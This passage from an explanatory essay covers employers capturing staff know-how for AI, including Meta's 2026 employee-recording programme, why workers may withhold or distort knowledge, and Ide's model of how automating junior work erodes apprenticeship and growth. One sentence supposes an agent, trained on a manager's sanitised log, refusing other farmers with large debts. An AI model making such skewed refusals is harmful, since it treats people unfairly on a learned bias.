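Employers can also try to collect what their staff know by recording them at work. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would do this with its US employees. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that he expected AI agents to eventually do most of the work, with people guiding and checking them. Meta said it wouldn't use the data in performance reviews.

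At first Meta's employees couldn't opt out of the programme. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 signed a petition to end it. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared they were training their replacements. In May, protesters left leaflets around several offices calling the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, 2026).

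In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. They could also request a permanent exemption, according to *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026). Later that month Meta suspended the programme, after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. It was still suspended in September, when Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

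According to Quartz (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the programme by arguing that models improve when they watch skilled people work. But the announcement to staff gave more modest examples of what models needed to learn, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Models can learn these from recordings alone, but Meta would probably need people's help to learn the reasons behind their choices.

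### Why a worker might hold back

Some employers have already found that they need practitioners' help. Sarah O'Connor's column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater. General models correctly identified news and documents relevant to the firm's investment decisions only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. A smaller model that Bridgewater fine-tuned with its own experts and data was correct about 85 per cent of the time.

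O'Connor also explains why experts might refuse to share what they know. A worker who hands over her knowledge may lose her job to the model, but if she keeps it to herself, her employer has to keep paying her for it. She may also lose her freedom to decide how to work. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches into American factories to write down the workers' rules of thumb. Managers then told each worker how to do the job and how long to take, and workers in some of the factories went on strike.

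Even people who keep their jobs may gain little by sharing. At the American software company that gave its support staff an AI assistant, the best workers' chats helped train it, but the weakest workers got most of the benefit.

The credit manager also has reasons not to record her decisions accurately. Anyone reading her log could see how often she had set aside the 60-day rule, and her note about the way Pryce talked would be embarrassing if he read it. She might leave his case out, or give a more respectable reason for her decision, such as the size of his debt. An agent that learned from that entry might refuse other farmers with large debts.

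Gaps in a recording can also mislead a model. A Meta employee who paused the recording during a delicate conversation may have left out the part of the day that required the most judgement.

There is little direct evidence that workers distort their records in this way. Meta's employees objected openly and Taylor's workers went on strike, but neither case shows that anyone secretly supplied false information. Experiments that record the screens of people hired for the purpose can't settle the question either, because those people have no job to protect.

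O'Connor expects workers whose knowledge is hard to write down to gain bargaining power, and employers whose staff distrust them to struggle. The supplier could pay the manager for keeping the log and promise not to use it against her. She is close to retirement and has little to lose, but a 30-year-old clerk would want to know what happens to his job once the log is complete.

### If nobody does the junior work

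Even if the manager shares everything she knows, some of it will go out of date, and the supplier will need someone who can notice when it does. People usually learn to do that by starting with simpler work, which is often the first work AI takes over.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating routine work affects what novices learn from experts. In the model, novices accept low pay for routine work because it brings them into contact with experts. They copy the best expert they meet, unless they have a better idea of their own, and later become experts themselves. If machines do the routine work more cheaply, today's experts earn more, but fewer novices learn from them.

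In the model, firms automate more junior work than is good for society because novices have no savings to pay for their training, and nobody takes account of the later generations who would have learned from them. If machines are expensive, skills keep spreading and growth is fastest. If machines are somewhat cheaper, growth continues more slowly. If they are cheap enough, expertise gradually dies out and growth stops.

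Ide estimates the fall in annual growth, in percentage points, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

where g is the growth rate beforehand (2 per cent), a is the share of junior tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 per cent). θ measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the number of years people spend as novices and then again as experts (20). Ide combines the result with other economists' estimates of the one-off gain from using AI.

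| | AI does 5% of junior tasks | AI does 30% of junior tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Fall in annual growth | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Slower growth has cancelled the gain | Within 15 years | Within 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | 2.72% lower | 14.15% lower |

Ide presents these figures as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast. The calculation assumes that AI only replaces novices, and it leaves out any discoveries AI helps to make, which could easily outweigh a loss of a third of a percentage point. The 65 per cent is a rough figure based on research into international trade and the spread of ideas. In the model, growth would recover if the loss of junior jobs lasted only 20 years, but the lost expertise would still wipe out the one-off gain.

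Researchers have observed part of this process. Ide cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or risen. The cause is still in dispute, and the fall doesn't show that the next generation will have worse judgement. Ide also cites Matthew Beane's finding that junior surgical staff's practical skills declined after hospitals adopted robots. This is closer to what the model predicts, though surgery may not be typical.

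### Rebuilding apprenticeship

AI could also make up for some of the lost training. Ide extends the model to include assistants that give advice an expert would otherwise need experience to work out. These assistants help people who learned too little as novices, but they also give novices less reason to learn, since the advice will be available later. In the model, tools that help novices do their own work better, for instance by preventing mistakes, don't have this drawback. They raise output and keep novices in contact with experts.

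Rousse and Scapini propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which employers would keep some jobs for novices, with assignments limited in scope but with real consequences. A novice would compare AI's answers with known examples, and a human mentor would explain why an answer was good or bad. Novices would also study a shared collection of AI's failures. A trainee accountant would do enough reconciliations by hand to notice when one looked wrong, but wouldn't have to do them all.

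Rousse and Scapini think that novices could see far more cases this way than in a traditional apprenticeship. The supplier's clerk now sees one harvest a year. With the manager's old files, he could decide 200 cases in a week, find out after each one what she did and whether the farmer paid, and ask an AI tutor to vary the facts. The support staff learned faster with an assistant and kept some of the gain when it broke down, which suggests that such training can work. But they were still answering customers themselves, so this doesn't show that people can learn a job that AI has taken over.

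Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, and it would cost money. An employer that trains a clerk may lose the clerk to a competitor, so employers have a reason to leave the training to others. Ide suggests governments could subsidise mentoring or tax the automation of junior work.

A cheaper option for the supplier is to have the clerk ring the late farmers in June while the agent keeps the notes. Somebody needs to make those calls, and in the earlier example each one was worth up to £92.50 for the information alone. The clerk will also hear how farmers like Pryce talk about the autumn, and in October he can check whether he judged them correctly.
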